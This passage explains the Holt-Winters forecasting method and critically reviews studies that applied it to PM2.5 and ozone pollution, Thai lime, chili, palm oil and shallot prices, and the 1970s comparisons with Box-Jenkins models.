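Air pollution has daily and yearly cycles, like electricity demand, but it depends much more on the weather. Most forecasting studies deal with small airborne particles. PM2.5 is the concentration of particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, and PM10 also includes larger particles, up to 10 micrometres. Monitoring stations report both in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). The smaller particles are especially harmful because they reach deep into the lungs and can enter the bloodstream, as Hung explains in *Modeling PM2.5 Concentrations in the Export Processing Area of Dhaka* (2025).

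A health agency mainly wants advance warning of days with dangerous air. Most studies of Holt-Winters instead measure the average error over all days, which is an easier test.

### Why pollution is seasonal and hard to forecast

*Enhancing Decomposition and Holt-Winters Weekly Forecasting of PM2.5 Concentrations* (Minsan, Minsan and Panichkitkosolkul, 2024) describes how the mountains around Chiang Mai, in northern Thailand, trap polluted air from November to April, when there is little wind. In the same months, farmers burn crop residues, forests catch fire and smoke drifts in from Myanmar and Laos. Temperature inversions, in which warm air lies above cooler air, keep the pollution near the ground. In colder countries, heating adds a winter peak.

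PM10 levels also follow a daily pattern. In Belo Horizonte, Brazil, they are highest from 7 to 10 am and from 6 to 10 pm (da Silva, López-Gonzales and colleagues, 2023, *Spatio-temporal visualization and forecasting of PM10 in the Brazilian state*).

Individual days are much less regular than these averages. A fire or a few days without wind can multiply the concentration, so the data are skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones. In Udon Thani, in north-eastern Thailand, hourly PM2.5 averaged 23 µg/m³ in 2023 and 2024 but reached 154. These figures come from Meesang, Baothong and colleagues (2026), in *Performance analysis of classical time series and machine learning models for PM2.5*, whose summary table swaps the PM2.5 and PM10 columns. The series contains readings of zero, which rule out the multiplicative form and logarithms, although these often suit skewed data. The robust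 version of Holt-Winters would keep an hour of smoke from distorting later forecasts, but it treats the events that the agency wants to predict as outliers.

Monitoring equipment also fails. Da Silva and colleagues started with 58 stations in the state of Minas Gerais and dropped 29, 28 of them because more than 35% of their PM10 readings were missing. Meesang and colleagues filled 311 missing hours of PM2.5 by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side of each gap. This is reasonable for a short gap, but it removes the daily pattern from a gap of a whole day. It also needs the next reading, which a forecaster does not yet have during a breakdown. A forecaster using Holt-Winters can instead treat the forecast error for a missing reading as zero, so that the level changes by the trend and the seasonal index stays the same.

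A policy change can make the seasonal indices wrong for years. If a ban on crop burning permanently lowers March pollution by 40 µg/m³, the March index in an additive monthly model with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 is still about 32 µg/m³ too high after three Marches under the ban.

### Hours, days and months

The season length depends on how often the data arrive. Monthly data have a yearly cycle of 12 periods. Daily data have a weekly cycle of 7 and a yearly one of about 365, while hourly data have cycles of 24, 168 and about 8,760. Standard Holt-Winters can use only one of these cycles. In a model of hourly data with m = 24, the seasonal terms capture that air quality is worse in the morning than in the afternoon, but not that it is worse in March than in August, so the level has to adjust as the seasons change. This is good enough for forecasting the next few hours, but not several months ahead.

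Averages are easier to forecast than single readings because they smooth out pollution episodes. If PM2.5 is 120 µg/m³ on one day and averages 30 on the other 29 days of the month, the monthly average is 33. A forecast of 33 would have no error, but it would not show that one day was dangerous. A forecast of the monthly maximum, 120, is closer to what a health agency needs, but even a perfect one would not show which day the maximum would occur.

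### Tests in Rio, Dhaka and Udon Thani

*Forecast of daily PM2.5 concentrations applying artificial neural networks and Holt–Winters models* (Ventura, Pinto et al., 2019) compared additive Holt-Winters with two neural networks at three sites in Rio de Janeiro. Each site had about 180 daily PM2.5 samples, one every sixth day from 2011 to 2013. One network used only past PM2.5, and the other also used temperature, humidity, wind speed and air pressure. The table gives the root mean squared error, in µg/m³, for the last ten samples.

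| Site | Holt-Winters | Network without weather | Network with weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 6.4 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Urban | 12.4 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Industrial | 14.9 | 11.9 | 9.3 |

Holt-Winters had the largest error at the industrial site, yet the abstract calls it the best method there, with the lowest error. It did best only on R², which measures how closely the estimates and observations move together. Over all three years, R² was 0.83 for Holt-Winters and 0.38 and 0.59 for the networks. But most of these observations were used to fit the models. An R² from a plot of estimates against observations also ignores bias, so it would still be 1 if every estimate were half the true value.

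The success of the weather network is uncertain too, because Ventura and colleagues chose its number of neurons by its error on the same ten samples. They may also have given Holt-Winters the wrong seasonal period. They describe its seasonality as four seasons a year, but sampling every six days gives about 61 samples a year. If the program used m = 4, its cycle lasted only 24 days and could not represent the wet and dry seasons.

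Holt-Winters did better in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Hung used one 24-hour sample of PM2.5 a month from a single site, fitted 11 methods to the samples from 2019 to 2022, and forecast the 12 samples from 2023. Holt-Winters came first, with a mean absolute error of 12.5 µg/m³, ahead of a neural network (14.1) and a seasonal ARIMA model (14.2). The largest Holt-Winters error was 33 µg/m³.

The naive forecast in this test repeated the last value of 2022 throughout 2023 and had an error of 34.3, so any method with a reasonable seasonal pattern should beat it. The 11 methods did not include a seasonal naive forecast, which would have repeated each month's value from 2022. With only 12 samples, the lead of 1.7 µg/m³ over the neural network could easily be due to chance.

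Hung then combined the three best methods by regression, which lowered the error to 7.8. He chose the three by their 2023 errors but does not say which data he used for the regression. If he used the 2023 values, the 7.8 measures how well the combination fits known data rather than how well it forecasts.

In Udon Thani, Meesang and colleagues found that a seasonal naive forecast beat Holt-Winters. They used hourly data from January 2023 to November 2024 and kept the last 140 days for testing. The best of their four machine learning methods was support vector regression, which fits a flexible curve relating each reading to earlier ones.

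| Mean absolute error, µg/m³ | PM2.5 | PM10 |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Seasonal naive | 8.1 | 12.4 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 8.8 | 13.0 |
| Holt-Winters | 10.0 | 14.1 |

Meesang and colleagues conclude that machine learning is far more accurate, but they tested the methods on different tasks. The machine learning methods used readings from one, two, three and 24 hours earlier, so they forecast only one hour ahead. The seasonal naive forecast repeated a single July day for 140 days. Holt-Winters apparently also forecast the whole period from one starting point.

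The MASE figures support this explanation. Here, a MASE of 1 means that the average error equals the average change from one hour to the next. Support vector regression had a MASE of 0.95 for PM2.5 and 1.00 for PM10, so it was hardly better than repeating the last hour's reading. A fair test would have updated Holt-Winters every hour as well.

The result is also weak evidence that the seasonal naive forecast is better than Holt-Winters. Meesang and colleagues set α and γ to 0.3 by hand and left out the trend. With hourly data and α = 0.3, the last eight hours have about 94% of the weight in the level, so a few hours in July largely determined the forecasts for the next four and a half months. Starting the forecasts a day earlier or later might have reversed the ranking. The test also ended in November, just before the worst months, December to April.

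By contrast, Talamanova and Pllana (2022) found in *Data-driven Real-time Short-term Prediction of Air Quality* that the simpler method, exponential smoothing, did better than ARIMA and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network when they considered both accuracy and computing time. An LSTM is a neural network that carries information forward through a sequence.

### Combining Holt-Winters with decomposition

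Minsan and Minsan (2026), in *Optimizing Combined Holt–Winters and Decomposition Forecasting Models with the Whale Optimization Algorithm*, forecast the highest daily PM2.5 average of each month at eight stations in and around Bangkok. They fitted the methods to data from 2021 to 2023 and tested them on the 12 months of 2024.

Their decomposition model consists of a straight-line trend and 12 fixed monthly indices. The combined forecast is a weighted average of its forecast D and the Holt-Winters forecast H:

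ŷ = wD + (1 − w)H

The paper prints the second weight as 1 + w, evidently a mistake for 1 − w. If decomposition predicts 60 µg/m³, Holt-Winters predicts 70 and w is 0.3, the combined forecast is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 70 = 67. Averaging helps when one forecast tends to be too high while the other is too low. This is plausible here because Holt-Winters adjusts to recent months and decomposition does not.

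The combination has 18 adjustable numbers: three smoothing parameters, two for the trend line, 12 monthly indices and the weight w. A grid with 11 values for each would have more than 10¹⁸ combinations, so Minsan and Minsan used the whale optimisation algorithm, a method of guided trial and error named after the way humpback whales hunt:

1. Start with 100 random sets of the 18 numbers, and calculate the error of each set on the training data.
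2. Move most of the sets towards the best one found so far, either directly or along a spiral, with some randomness.
3. Move other sets towards randomly chosen ones, mainly in the early rounds, so that the search does not settle too soon.
4. Calculate the errors again and repeat, with smaller steps as the search goes on.

The search ended after 300 rounds, after 30 seconds, or after 50 rounds without improvement. It looks only for values that fit the past data well and uses no knowledge of how pollution behaves.

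One of the two whale-fitted combinations, additive or multiplicative, had the lowest MAPE at four of the eight stations, including a tie at one of them. Minsan and Minsan take this as evidence of superior accuracy. The averages over all eight stations give a different picture:

| Average MAPE in 2024 | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters, whale-fitted | 19.5% | 20.5% |
| Decomposition, whale-fitted | 18.3% | 17.6% |
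| Combination, whale-fitted | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| Combination, fitted by classical methods | 17.9% | 17.6% |

The Box-Jenkins models averaged 34.3% and the LSTM network 27.4%, so all the versions in the table did better than them. But the classically fitted combination, which estimates the two models separately and then chooses w, was more accurate on average than the whale-fitted one. The classically fitted combination was no better than multiplicative decomposition alone, so the test gives little support for adding Holt-Winters.

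The whale algorithm probably overfitted the training data. Compared with classical fitting, it lowered the average training error by 22% in the additive form and 30% in the multiplicative form, but raised the average MAPE in the test year by 16% and 11%, respectively. With 18 numbers to fit and only 36 months of data, a better search can match the noise more closely.

The count of four stations also depends on choosing the better form, additive or multiplicative, after seeing the results, which a forecaster at the end of 2023 could not have done. At one Bangkok station, the multiplicative combination had the lowest MAPE of all ten methods, 18.9%, while the additive one had 33.7%.

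In the northern Thai study, Minsan and colleagues used a similar method, cuckoo search, to fit Holt-Winters to weekly PM2.5 in eight provinces. It lowered the training error by at most 0.3% compared with a grid search of 1,030,301 combinations of the three smoothing parameters. In Chiang Mai, where the training error fell most, the MAPE over the next two years was 56% with the cuckoo search parameters, up from 40% with the grid search parameters. Parameters that fit the past almost equally well can therefore give very different forecasts far ahead, and the training error does not show which set will forecast better.

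### Few stations and single starting points

All these tests of Holt-Winters used, or seem to have used, a single starting point for their forecasts. If the test year has an unusually bad dry season, methods that forecast high pollution look accurate at every station in the region, so the results from eight stations in one city are not independent.

The best method often varies by location. In northern Thailand, Minsan and colleagues selected decomposition in four provinces, Holt-Winters in two, and Box-Jenkins and an LSTM network in one each. *Spatiotemporal distribution, trend, forecast, and influencing factors*, a study of six stations in Nagasaki Prefecture, Japan, also selected different methods for different stations. Local conditions or chance may explain some of this variation. Telling them apart would require checking whether the best method at a station in one year is also the best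 there the next year.

Air-quality forecasts can be tested at many stations or from many starting dates. Mahajan, Chen and Tsai (2018), in *Short-Term PM2.5 Forecasting Using Exponential Smoothing Method*, evaluated exponential smoothing with drift, a non-seasonal relative of Holt-Winters, at 132 stations around Taichung in Taiwan. Gondal, Ul Qudous and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable PM2.5 Forecasting for Urban Air Quality*, did not test Holt-Winters, but they forecast hourly PM2.5 in Beijing from 23 weekly starting points, with and without a correction based on recent errors. For their ARIMA-type model, the interval for the improvement included zero, so 23 weeks were not enough to show that the correction helped.

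The Holt-Winters test in Udon Thani included a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last seasonal cycle. The tests in Rio, Dhaka, Bangkok and northern Thailand did not, so they do not show whether Holt-Winters was more accurate than that method.

### Forecasting days above a health limit

A method can have a low average error and never predict a dangerous day. Suppose that in one season, PM2.5 is 15 µg/m³ on windy days, which are nine out of ten, and 65 on calm days. If past readings don't help predict the wind, the forecast with the smallest squared error is the average, 20, every day. The World Health Organization's daily guideline in the Rio study is 25, so this forecast misses every day above the guideline.

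Exceedances can also be too rare for an ordinary test. At the rural site in Rio, only five of about 180 samples were above 25 µg/m³. A forecaster who never gave a warning there would have been right 97% of the time, and a test set of ten samples would contain an average of 0.3 exceedances. The urban site had 35 exceedances in 2011 but only eight in 2013. Ventura and colleagues write that Holt-Winters estimated peaks poorly at both sites, but they do not count the exceedances that any method predicted.

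The MAPE makes the problem worse because it depends mostly on accuracy when the air is clean. In the Thai province of Mae Hong Son, the Box-Jenkins model had a lower MAPE than decomposition (40% against 56%) but a higher root mean squared error (28.9 against 24.4). The root mean squared error is more relevant to a health agency because it gives more weight to large misses.

Marrakchi, Bergam and colleagues (2023), in *A hybrid model for predicting air quality combining Holt–Winters and Deep Learning*, focused on predicting peaks in ozone, a gas that irritates the lungs. They used daily concentrations from Tangier, Morocco, from 2010 to 2014. They fitted Holt-Winters to the data, then gave the fitted values to an LSTM network, which produced the final forecast.

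Most of the drop in root mean squared error, from 12.4 for Holt-Winters to 0.055 for the hybrid, seems to come from a change of units. Marrakchi and colleagues rescaled the data to run from 0 to 1 for the network. If the original values ran from about 0 to 200, as their graph suggests, 0.055 corresponds to about 11 in the original units. A measure of agreement that does not depend on the units rose only from 0.89 to 0.91.

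The peaks were judged by how close the curves were on a graph, which can be misleading. The fitted α was 0.83, so the forecast mostly follows the previous day's ozone level. If ozone jumps from 80 to 160, the forecast for the day of the jump is still about 80, and the forecast for the next day is about 146, leaving aside trend and season. The warning therefore comes a day late, but on a graph of more than a thousand days, the forecast and actual peaks look almost identical.

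A proper test counts the exceedances predicted, the exceedances missed and the false alarms, and compares them with those of a simple rule, such as warning whenever today's value is above the limit. The forecaster also needs the probability of an exceedance as well as a point forecast. Suppose the forecast is 20 µg/m³, the limit is 25, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 8. The chance of an exceedance is then about 27%. If a missed day is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the agency should warn whenever the chance is above 20%, so it should warn here even though the forecast is below the limit. Because pollution errors are skewed, it is safer to estimate the chance from the share of past days in the same season when the measured value exceeded the forecast by more than 5 µg/m³.

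Changing the threshold cannot add information that past readings lack. *A Comprehensive Review of Data-Driven Techniques for Air Pollution Concentration Forecasting* describes a study in Krakow, Poland, that used sodar data to predict episodes of high PM10. Sodar measures conditions in the air above a city by sending up sound and recording the echo. Sodar data or a good weather forecast can indicate that the air is about to become still, before particles build up. Holt-Winters can react only after the concentration has risen, so on its own it is better suited to planning for the usual bad season than to daily health warnings.

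## Prices of limes and other crops

Many crop prices have a yearly pattern because supply follows the harvest. Farmers who know this pattern can plan when to plant and sell, but unusual weather can disrupt the pattern. Researchers in Thailand have tested Holt-Winters on the prices of limes, chili, lemongrass, palm oil and shallots. Most of them published their price tables, so readers can recalculate many of the results.

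### Why Thai limes cost most from March to May

Booranawong and Booranawong (2017) explain in *An Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Method with Designed Input Data Assignments* that Thai farmers grow and harvest few limes in the hot season because of the weather. Demand does not fall with supply, since many Thai dishes and drinks contain lime. Khaosod English reported in *Lime prices hit 80 baht per kg amid drought* (2026) that the price of large limes at a market in Yala, in southern Thailand, rose from 20–30 to 80 baht per kilogram after more than a month of hot weather. A vendor said this happened every dry season and customers kept buying as usual.

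The time of year when limes cost most depends on where they grow. The United States imports nearly all its limes from Mexico, and the USDA Economic Research Service reports that they usually cost most there in winter.

At Simummuang, a large market in Pathum Thani, near Bangkok, the average lime price from 2011 to 2015 was 447 baht in March, 543 in April and 450 in May, but only 183 in July. (The published tables do not give the quantity these prices cover.) The price peaked in March in 2011, in April from 2012 to 2014, and in May in 2015 and 2016. When the peak comes late, a seasonal forecast is too high before it and too low after it. In June 2016, for example, limes still cost 473 baht, compared with 298 a year earlier.

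### Three methods on the same prices

In *Double exponential smoothing and Holt-Winters methods with optimal initial values*, Booranawong and Booranawong (2018) compared Holt's trend method with the additive and multiplicative forms of Holt-Winters. They used monthly Simummuang prices of limes, chili and lemongrass from January 2011 to September 2016. For both seasonal forms, they took the starting level and seasonal indices from the 2011 prices and set the starting trend to zero. They then used a spreadsheet program to find the smoothing parameters with the lowest MAPE.

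The two Holt-Winters forms gave the best forecasts for limes, while the trend method gave the best forecasts for chili and lemongrass. The table gives the lime results. Its MAPE figures come from the 2017 paper, which used the same prices and found nearly the same parameters.

| Limes | α | β | γ | MAPE, 2012–2016 | October 2016 | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt's trend method | 1 | 0 | – | 28.6% | 270.6 | 270.6 | 270.6 |
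| Multiplicative | 0.0425 | 0 | 0.5489 | 24.7% | 259.8 | 236.2 | 203.2 |
| Additive | 0.0452 | about 0 | 0.6263 | 23.8% | 252.4 | 229.8 | 192.8 |

This is weak evidence for Holt-Winters. The errors come from the same months that the program used to choose the parameters, and the data cover less than six years. Holt's method was also easy to beat, because with α = 1, β = 0 and a starting trend of zero, it just repeats the last price. The study did not include a seasonal naive forecast.

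Chili prices have no regular season. The yearly peak came in August 2011, January 2012, May 2013, January 2014 and June 2015. Seasonal indices are of little use for such a series. The trend method did best because its parameters, α = 0.86 and β = 0, kept its forecasts close to the last price.

The lemongrass forecasts show that a small one-step error does not guarantee accurate forecasts for later months. The trend method had the lowest MAPE, but with α = 0.94 and β = 0.89 it extended almost the whole of the latest price fall. From an actual price of 128 baht in September 2016, it forecast 106 in October, 83 in November and 61 in December. Extended further, the forecast falls below zero in March 2017.

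The multiplicative form predicted the opposite, a rise to 335 baht in December. That is 2.6 times the September price, almost exactly the same ratio as in 2011, the year used to set the starting indices. From 2012 to 2015, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Although γ was 1, α was 0.96, so each update adjusted the seasonal index by only about 4% of the forecast error. As a result, the unusual December of 2011 still affected the forecast five years later.

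### One lime price, step by step

The average price of limes in 2011, 142.76 baht, is the starting level. The January price was 71.77 baht, so the January index is 71.77/142.76 = 0.503. With no trend, the forecast for January 2012 is 142.76 × 0.503 = 71.77 baht, the same as the price in January 2011.

The actual price was 265.16. The multiplicative updates are:

ℓ = 0.0425 × 265.16/0.503 + 0.9575 × 142.76 = 159.1

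s = 0.5489 × 265.16/159.1 + 0.4511 × 0.503 = 1.142

The January price was 3.7 times the forecast. The method raises the level by only 11% but more than doubles the January index, so it treats most of the rise as part of the usual January pattern. Its forecast for February is 159.1 × 0.771 = 122.6, but the actual price was 369.66.

The large γ may partly correct for an unusual first year. In 2011, the April price was 1.3 times the year's average, but in the next four years it was 1.8 to 2.0 times the average. The December price was 31% above the average in 2011 and 31% to 50% below it in later years. For each of the three crops, the October 2011 price also equals the November 2011 price, which suggests that someone filled in a missing month. A γ of 0.55 removes more than half of the old index at each update, so after two years only about 20% of the 2011 value remains.

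A second likely reason is that the indices also capture some of the change in the price level. Lime prices doubled between 2011 and 2012, but with α = 0.0425 the level rose too slowly to match them. By the end of 2012 it had reached only 210 baht, although the year's average price was 296. The indices made up much of the difference, and their average rose from 1 to 1.31.

A recalculation supports this second reason. If the starting values come from 2012 instead of 2011 and α stays the same, the average error from January 2013 to September 2016 is 21.6% with the published γ and 25.0% with a γ of 0.2. A large γ therefore helps even without the unusual first year. The January index of 1.142 is not evidence that limes cost 14% more than average in January.

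### The missing seasonal naive forecast

Readers can recalculate every multiplicative forecast from the published prices and parameters and compare it with two simple benchmarks, the seasonal naive forecast and the average price for the same month over all earlier years.

| MAPE for lime prices | Multiplicative Holt-Winters | Seasonal naive | Average of earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 37.1% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
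| 2013 | 20.8% | 18.0% | 33.7% |
| 2014 | 19.6% | 20.6% | 26.7% |
| 2015 | 19.7% | 25.0% | 12.8% |
| January–September 2016 | 27.0% | 26.7% | 25.7% |
| 2013–2016 together | 21.4% | 22.3% | 24.6% |

All three forecasts did badly in 2012, when they were based only on 2011, a year of low prices. From 2013 on, Holt-Winters beat the seasonal naive forecast by less than one percentage point. Its parameters had been chosen to fit these same months, so the lead might disappear in a test on new data. Holt-Winters also used prices up to the previous month, while the other two forecasts could have been made at the start of each year.

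The average of earlier years did best in 2015 and 2016 but worst in 2013 and 2014. It always included the low prices of 2011, so it was too low while prices rose and came closer when they fell back.

### Smoothing an average year

In their two 2017 papers, Booranawong and Booranawong found that simpler methods beat both forms of Holt-Winters on the same lime prices. They got this result by giving the simpler methods 12 numbers that represented a typical year instead of the 60 monthly prices from 2011 to 2015.

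Booranawong and Booranawong tried five versions of the typical year: last year's prices, the average for each month, the median, and two weighted averages that favoured recent years. The plain average worked best. They then smoothed it along the calendar, so that

forecast for April = α × average April price + (1 − α) × forecast for March

With α = 0.5, the forecast for April 2016, calculated without any 2016 prices, is 0.5 × 542.5 + 0.5 × 349.4 = 446 baht. The actual price was 422 baht.

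This method had a MAPE of 9.9% in 2015 and 13.7% in the first nine months of 2016. Over both periods, its error was 11.5%, compared with 22.9% for the multiplicative form and 21.9% for the additive form. But Booranawong and Booranawong chose the α that gave the lowest error on the same months they were forecasting, which was 0.8 for 2015 and 0.5 for 2016. Keeping 0.8 for 2016 would have given an error of 20.9%, still lower than the 27.0% of multiplicative Holt-Winters.

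In *Simple and Double Exponential Smoothing Methods with Designed Input Data*, Booranawong and Booranawong (2017) applied Holt's trend method to the same average year and got an even lower error, with a MAPE of 7.0% from February to September 2016. The fitted α was 0.94 and β was about 0, so each forecast was close to the average price for the previous month. For example, the April forecast was 436 baht, near the March average of 447.

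In effect, the method moved the average year one month later. This suited 2016, when the peak came late. Without the shift, the average year had an error of 28.7% over the same eight months. In 2015, the same shift would have raised the error for February to December from 11.8% to 16.6%. Nobody could have known at the end of 2015 that the next season would be late, so the 7.0% error is weak evidence of how accurate the method will be in future years.

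These results do not conflict with the 2018 study. That study applied Holt's method to raw prices without accounting for the season, so the method was less accurate than Holt-Winters. In the 2017 papers, the 12 averages already contained the seasonal pattern, and the smoothing only had to adjust its height and timing. The test years also favoured an average that included 2011.

None of the three papers compares its forecasts for October to December 2016 with actual prices. Their data all end in September 2016, although Booranawong and Booranawong revised the paper on the trend method in October 2017, when those prices were known.

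### Palm oil: a seasonal method without a season

Suppalakpanya, Nikhom and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting oil palm and crude palm oil data in Thailand*, tested five methods on monthly data from 2005 to 2017. Besides Holt's trend method and the two standard forms of Holt-Winters, they used two newer variants of the additive form. The extended variant has a fourth parameter, δ, which controls how much of the old seasonal index the level equation subtracts:

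ℓₜ = αyₜ − δsₜ₋ₘ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

This is the ordinary additive form when δ = α and the other new variant, which its inventor called the improved form, when δ = 1.

For prices, Holt's method and the extended variant had the lowest errors. The extended variant's MAPE was 10.4% for palm fruit and 7.1% for crude palm oil. But its fitted parameters were α = 1, β = 0, δ = 0 and γ at or close to 1. The level then equals the latest price, so the new seasonal index, which is the difference between the two, is zero. After one year, the seasonal component disappears and the variant works the same way as Holt's method.

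Both methods therefore forecast the last price plus a tiny fixed step. The step for crude palm oil is the average monthly change between January and December 2005, (16.82 − 16.65)/11 = 0.015 baht per kilogram. The last price was 19.12 baht, so the forecasts for the first three months of 2018 are 19.14, 19.15 and 19.17. Suppalakpanya and colleagues conclude that prices will probably be stable, but a method with these parameters predicts almost constant prices regardless of market conditions, and here the price had just fallen from 31.40 to 19.12 baht within a year.

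Because β was 0, the method never corrected the starting trend. This may explain why accuracy differed significantly among the four starting trends that Suppalakpanya, Nikhom and colleagues tried on palm oil data up to February 2018 in *An Evaluation of Holt-Winters Methods with Different Initial Trend Values*. A trend based on the first two crude palm oil prices, 16.65 and 14.10 baht, would be −2.55 baht a month, and that error would stay in every later forecast.

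Production is more clearly seasonal than prices, and the two new variants forecast it best, with the extended one having an error of 10.9%. Their forecasts for early 2018 were less convincing. In the last quarter of 2017, production was 91% higher than a year earlier, in months when it normally falls. This produced a high estimate of the level, and adding the usual spring rise gave a forecast of about 333,000 tonnes for March 2018. The highest monthly figure in the previous 13 years was 253,000 tonnes.

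### Shallots: the best and the worst method in one test

Kasemset, Phuruan and Opassuwan (2023), in *Shallot Price Forecasting Models*, fitted four methods to monthly shallot prices in northern Thailand from 2014 to 2019 and compared the forecasts for 2020 with actual prices. The hybrid method in the table first uses an ARIMA model, then an LSTM network to forecast what the ARIMA model leaves unexplained.

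| Method | MAPE | Root mean squared error, baht | Forecast for December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters, additive | 10.9% | 14.9 | 70.5 |
| Hybrid | 13.6% | 10.3 | 88.2 |
| LSTM network | 15.0% | 10.5 | 98.9 |
| ARIMA | 16.6% | 11.6 | 91.6 |

Of the four methods, Holt-Winters had the lowest MAPE but the largest root mean squared error. From January to May, its average error was 1.3 baht, compared with 8.8 for the hybrid. In December, the price jumped to 113.5 baht. All four methods missed the jump, but Holt-Winters had the largest error. Its forecast was 43 baht too low, and that month accounts for 69% of its total squared error.

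Kasemset and colleagues rate the hybrid best because it had the lowest root mean squared error and mean absolute error. Its mean absolute error was only slightly lower than that of Holt-Winters, at 8.5 baht against 9.0. Holt-Winters would have been more useful to a farmer selling in spring, and the hybrid to someone storing shallots until December. One test year is not enough to show which method is better in general.

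It is also unclear whether weather data helped. Kasemset and colleagues write that the LSTM network considers temperature and rainfall, but they list only one input variable, the shallot price.

### Price shocks and changes of policy

The causes of a price jump often lie outside the price series. Heavy rain in the Mexican state of Veracruz in autumn 2013 reduced the lime harvest. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, the price of Mexican limes in the United States peaked at $79.65 per 40-pound carton in April 2014, more than three times the price a year earlier. A buyer who followed the weather and the harvest could have expected a shortage months before the peak, but Holt-Winters could respond only once prices had risen.

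A temporary shock can also distort later seasonal forecasts. *Thailand Floods Spike Food Prices as Fuel Costs Hit Transport* (Tomas, 2026) reported that floods in October 2026 damaged Thai crops and pushed up food prices. Suppose a flood like this had doubled the lime price in October 2016, from the multiplicative forecast of 260 baht to 520. With the fitted parameters, the level would rise by only 4%, so the November forecast would increase from 236 to 246 baht, even if the shortage continued. But the October index would rise from 1.15 to 1.73, so the method would predict much of the flood's effect again in October 2017, with a forecast of 407 baht.

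A larger α would improve the November forecast but worsen forecasts when a jump is short-lived. Crude palm oil rose from 31 baht per kilogram in October 2010 to 58 in January 2011, then fell from 57 in February to 36 in March. A forecast that repeats the last price was 25% too low for January and 59% too high for March. A seasonal naive forecast would have avoided neither error, and it would have predicted 58 baht for January 2012, when the price was 32.

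Government policy can change prices just as abruptly. Thailand adjusts the share of palm-based biodiesel in diesel fuel between 3% and 7%, depending on the supply of palm oil. Raising the share to use up a surplus increases demand and supports the price. Past prices reflect earlier decisions but contain no information about the next one. Suppalakpanya and colleagues hope that forecasts will guide this policy, but officials who act on a forecast of low prices may prevent those prices. Officials need to know what would happen under each possible share, which a method that uses only past prices cannot predict.

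Farmers can also change the price pattern. Kasemset and colleagues suggest that the high shallot prices of 2020 might lead farmers to plant more. A larger harvest would then push prices down, while Holt-Winters would still base its forecasts on the earlier high prices. Data on planted area would give an earlier warning, because farmers plant the crop months before it reaches the market.

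## How accurate the method is compared with others

The tests on electricity demand, air quality and crop prices each covered only a few series, and the best method often differed between series. Researchers began to compare methods across many series in the 1970s. At that time, the main alternative to Holt-Winters was the Box-Jenkins procedure, in which an analyst studies each series and chooses an ARIMA model for it.

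### The dispute with Box-Jenkins

In 1974, Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared Holt-Winters with Box-Jenkins on more than 100 macroeconomic series, and D. J. Reid published a similar study a year later. Chatfield reports that Box-Jenkins was more accurate for about two-thirds of the series, sometimes by a wide margin. Holt-Winters was rarely more than slightly better on the rest. The advantage of Box-Jenkins was smaller for forecasts further ahead.

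Chatfield thought it remarkable that Holt-Winters beat Box-Jenkins as often as a third of the time. Box-Jenkins offers a much wider choice of models, and an analyst had chosen one for every series. The Holt-Winters forecasts came from a program that applied the multiplicative form to seasonal data without anyone looking at a plot. Chatfield argued that a fair test would give both methods the same attention, and he asked Newbold for series on which Holt-Winters had done badly.

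Newbold sent seven monthly series. On the six seasonal ones, the mean squared error of Box-Jenkins had been only 0.4 to 0.7 times that of Holt-Winters. On the seventh, the yield on short-term government securities, it had been 0.8 to 0.9 times as large. Only these ratios survived, not the fitted models or the errors themselves. Chatfield therefore ran automatic Holt-Winters again and measured his improvements against his own run. In the notation used here, its fitted parameters were:

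| Series | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield on government securities | 0.8 | 0.20 | – |
| Television licences | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Young recruits to the National Coal Board | 0.4 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Employment in Canadian manufacturing | 0.6 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Output of Canadian manufacturing | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Unemployment in Belgium | 0.6 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Hourly earnings in Canadian manufacturing | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

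Reid had given 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 as typical values for the smoothing parameters. With these values, each update corrects a seasonal index by γ(1 − α) = 24% of the error, compared with 32% to 70% for the fitted values. A firm that used the typical values would therefore have followed changes in these seasonal patterns too slowly.

The automatic forecasts still explained between 77% and 99% of the variance in the test periods. These percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because in a series with a strong trend even a forecast that repeats the last value explains most of the variance.

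### What the automatic program got wrong

The program kept using seasonal indices for the television licences series long after the seasonal pattern had disappeared. When Chatfield removed them, the mean squared error in the test period fell by more than half. Box-Jenkins had beaten the automatic forecasts for this series by only 30% to 40%, so looking at a plot of the data probably improved accuracy more than switching to Box-Jenkins would have.

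The fault was different for the government yield, where Holt-Winters lost because Newbold and Granger had restricted α to the range from 0 to 1. This series behaves almost like a random walk, except that one rise tends to follow another. Chatfield fitted an ARIMA model that forecasts the latest value plus 0.36 times the latest error, and its mean squared error was 31% lower than that of standard Holt-Winters. This model is simple exponential smoothing with α = 1.36, and the two programs gave identical forecasts once he set the starting trend to zero and let α exceed 1.

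Discarding early data helped less. Chatfield left out the first two years of the recruitment and unemployment series, when the seasonal swings were larger, and the first six years of the licence series. The forecasts did not improve on average, because the old observations already had almost no weight.

He also compared two sets of starting values. Newbold and Granger had used first-year averages and a trend of zero, while he had estimated the trend and seasonal factors from two years of data. The simpler values did somewhat better on average in the test periods, and for Belgian unemployment their mean squared error was 41% lower. In the fitting period, however, their fit to that series was 55% worse.

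With α = 0.6 and γ = 1, only about 1% of an error in a starting index remains after the nine years of fitting data. The starting values therefore probably affected the unemployment forecasts only through the fitted parameters. Chatfield leaned towards recommending the simpler starting values, but he fitted the method to 6 to 17 years of data. His advice is riskier for a firm with three years of data, because errors in the starting indices have had little time to fade.

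### Errors that come in runs

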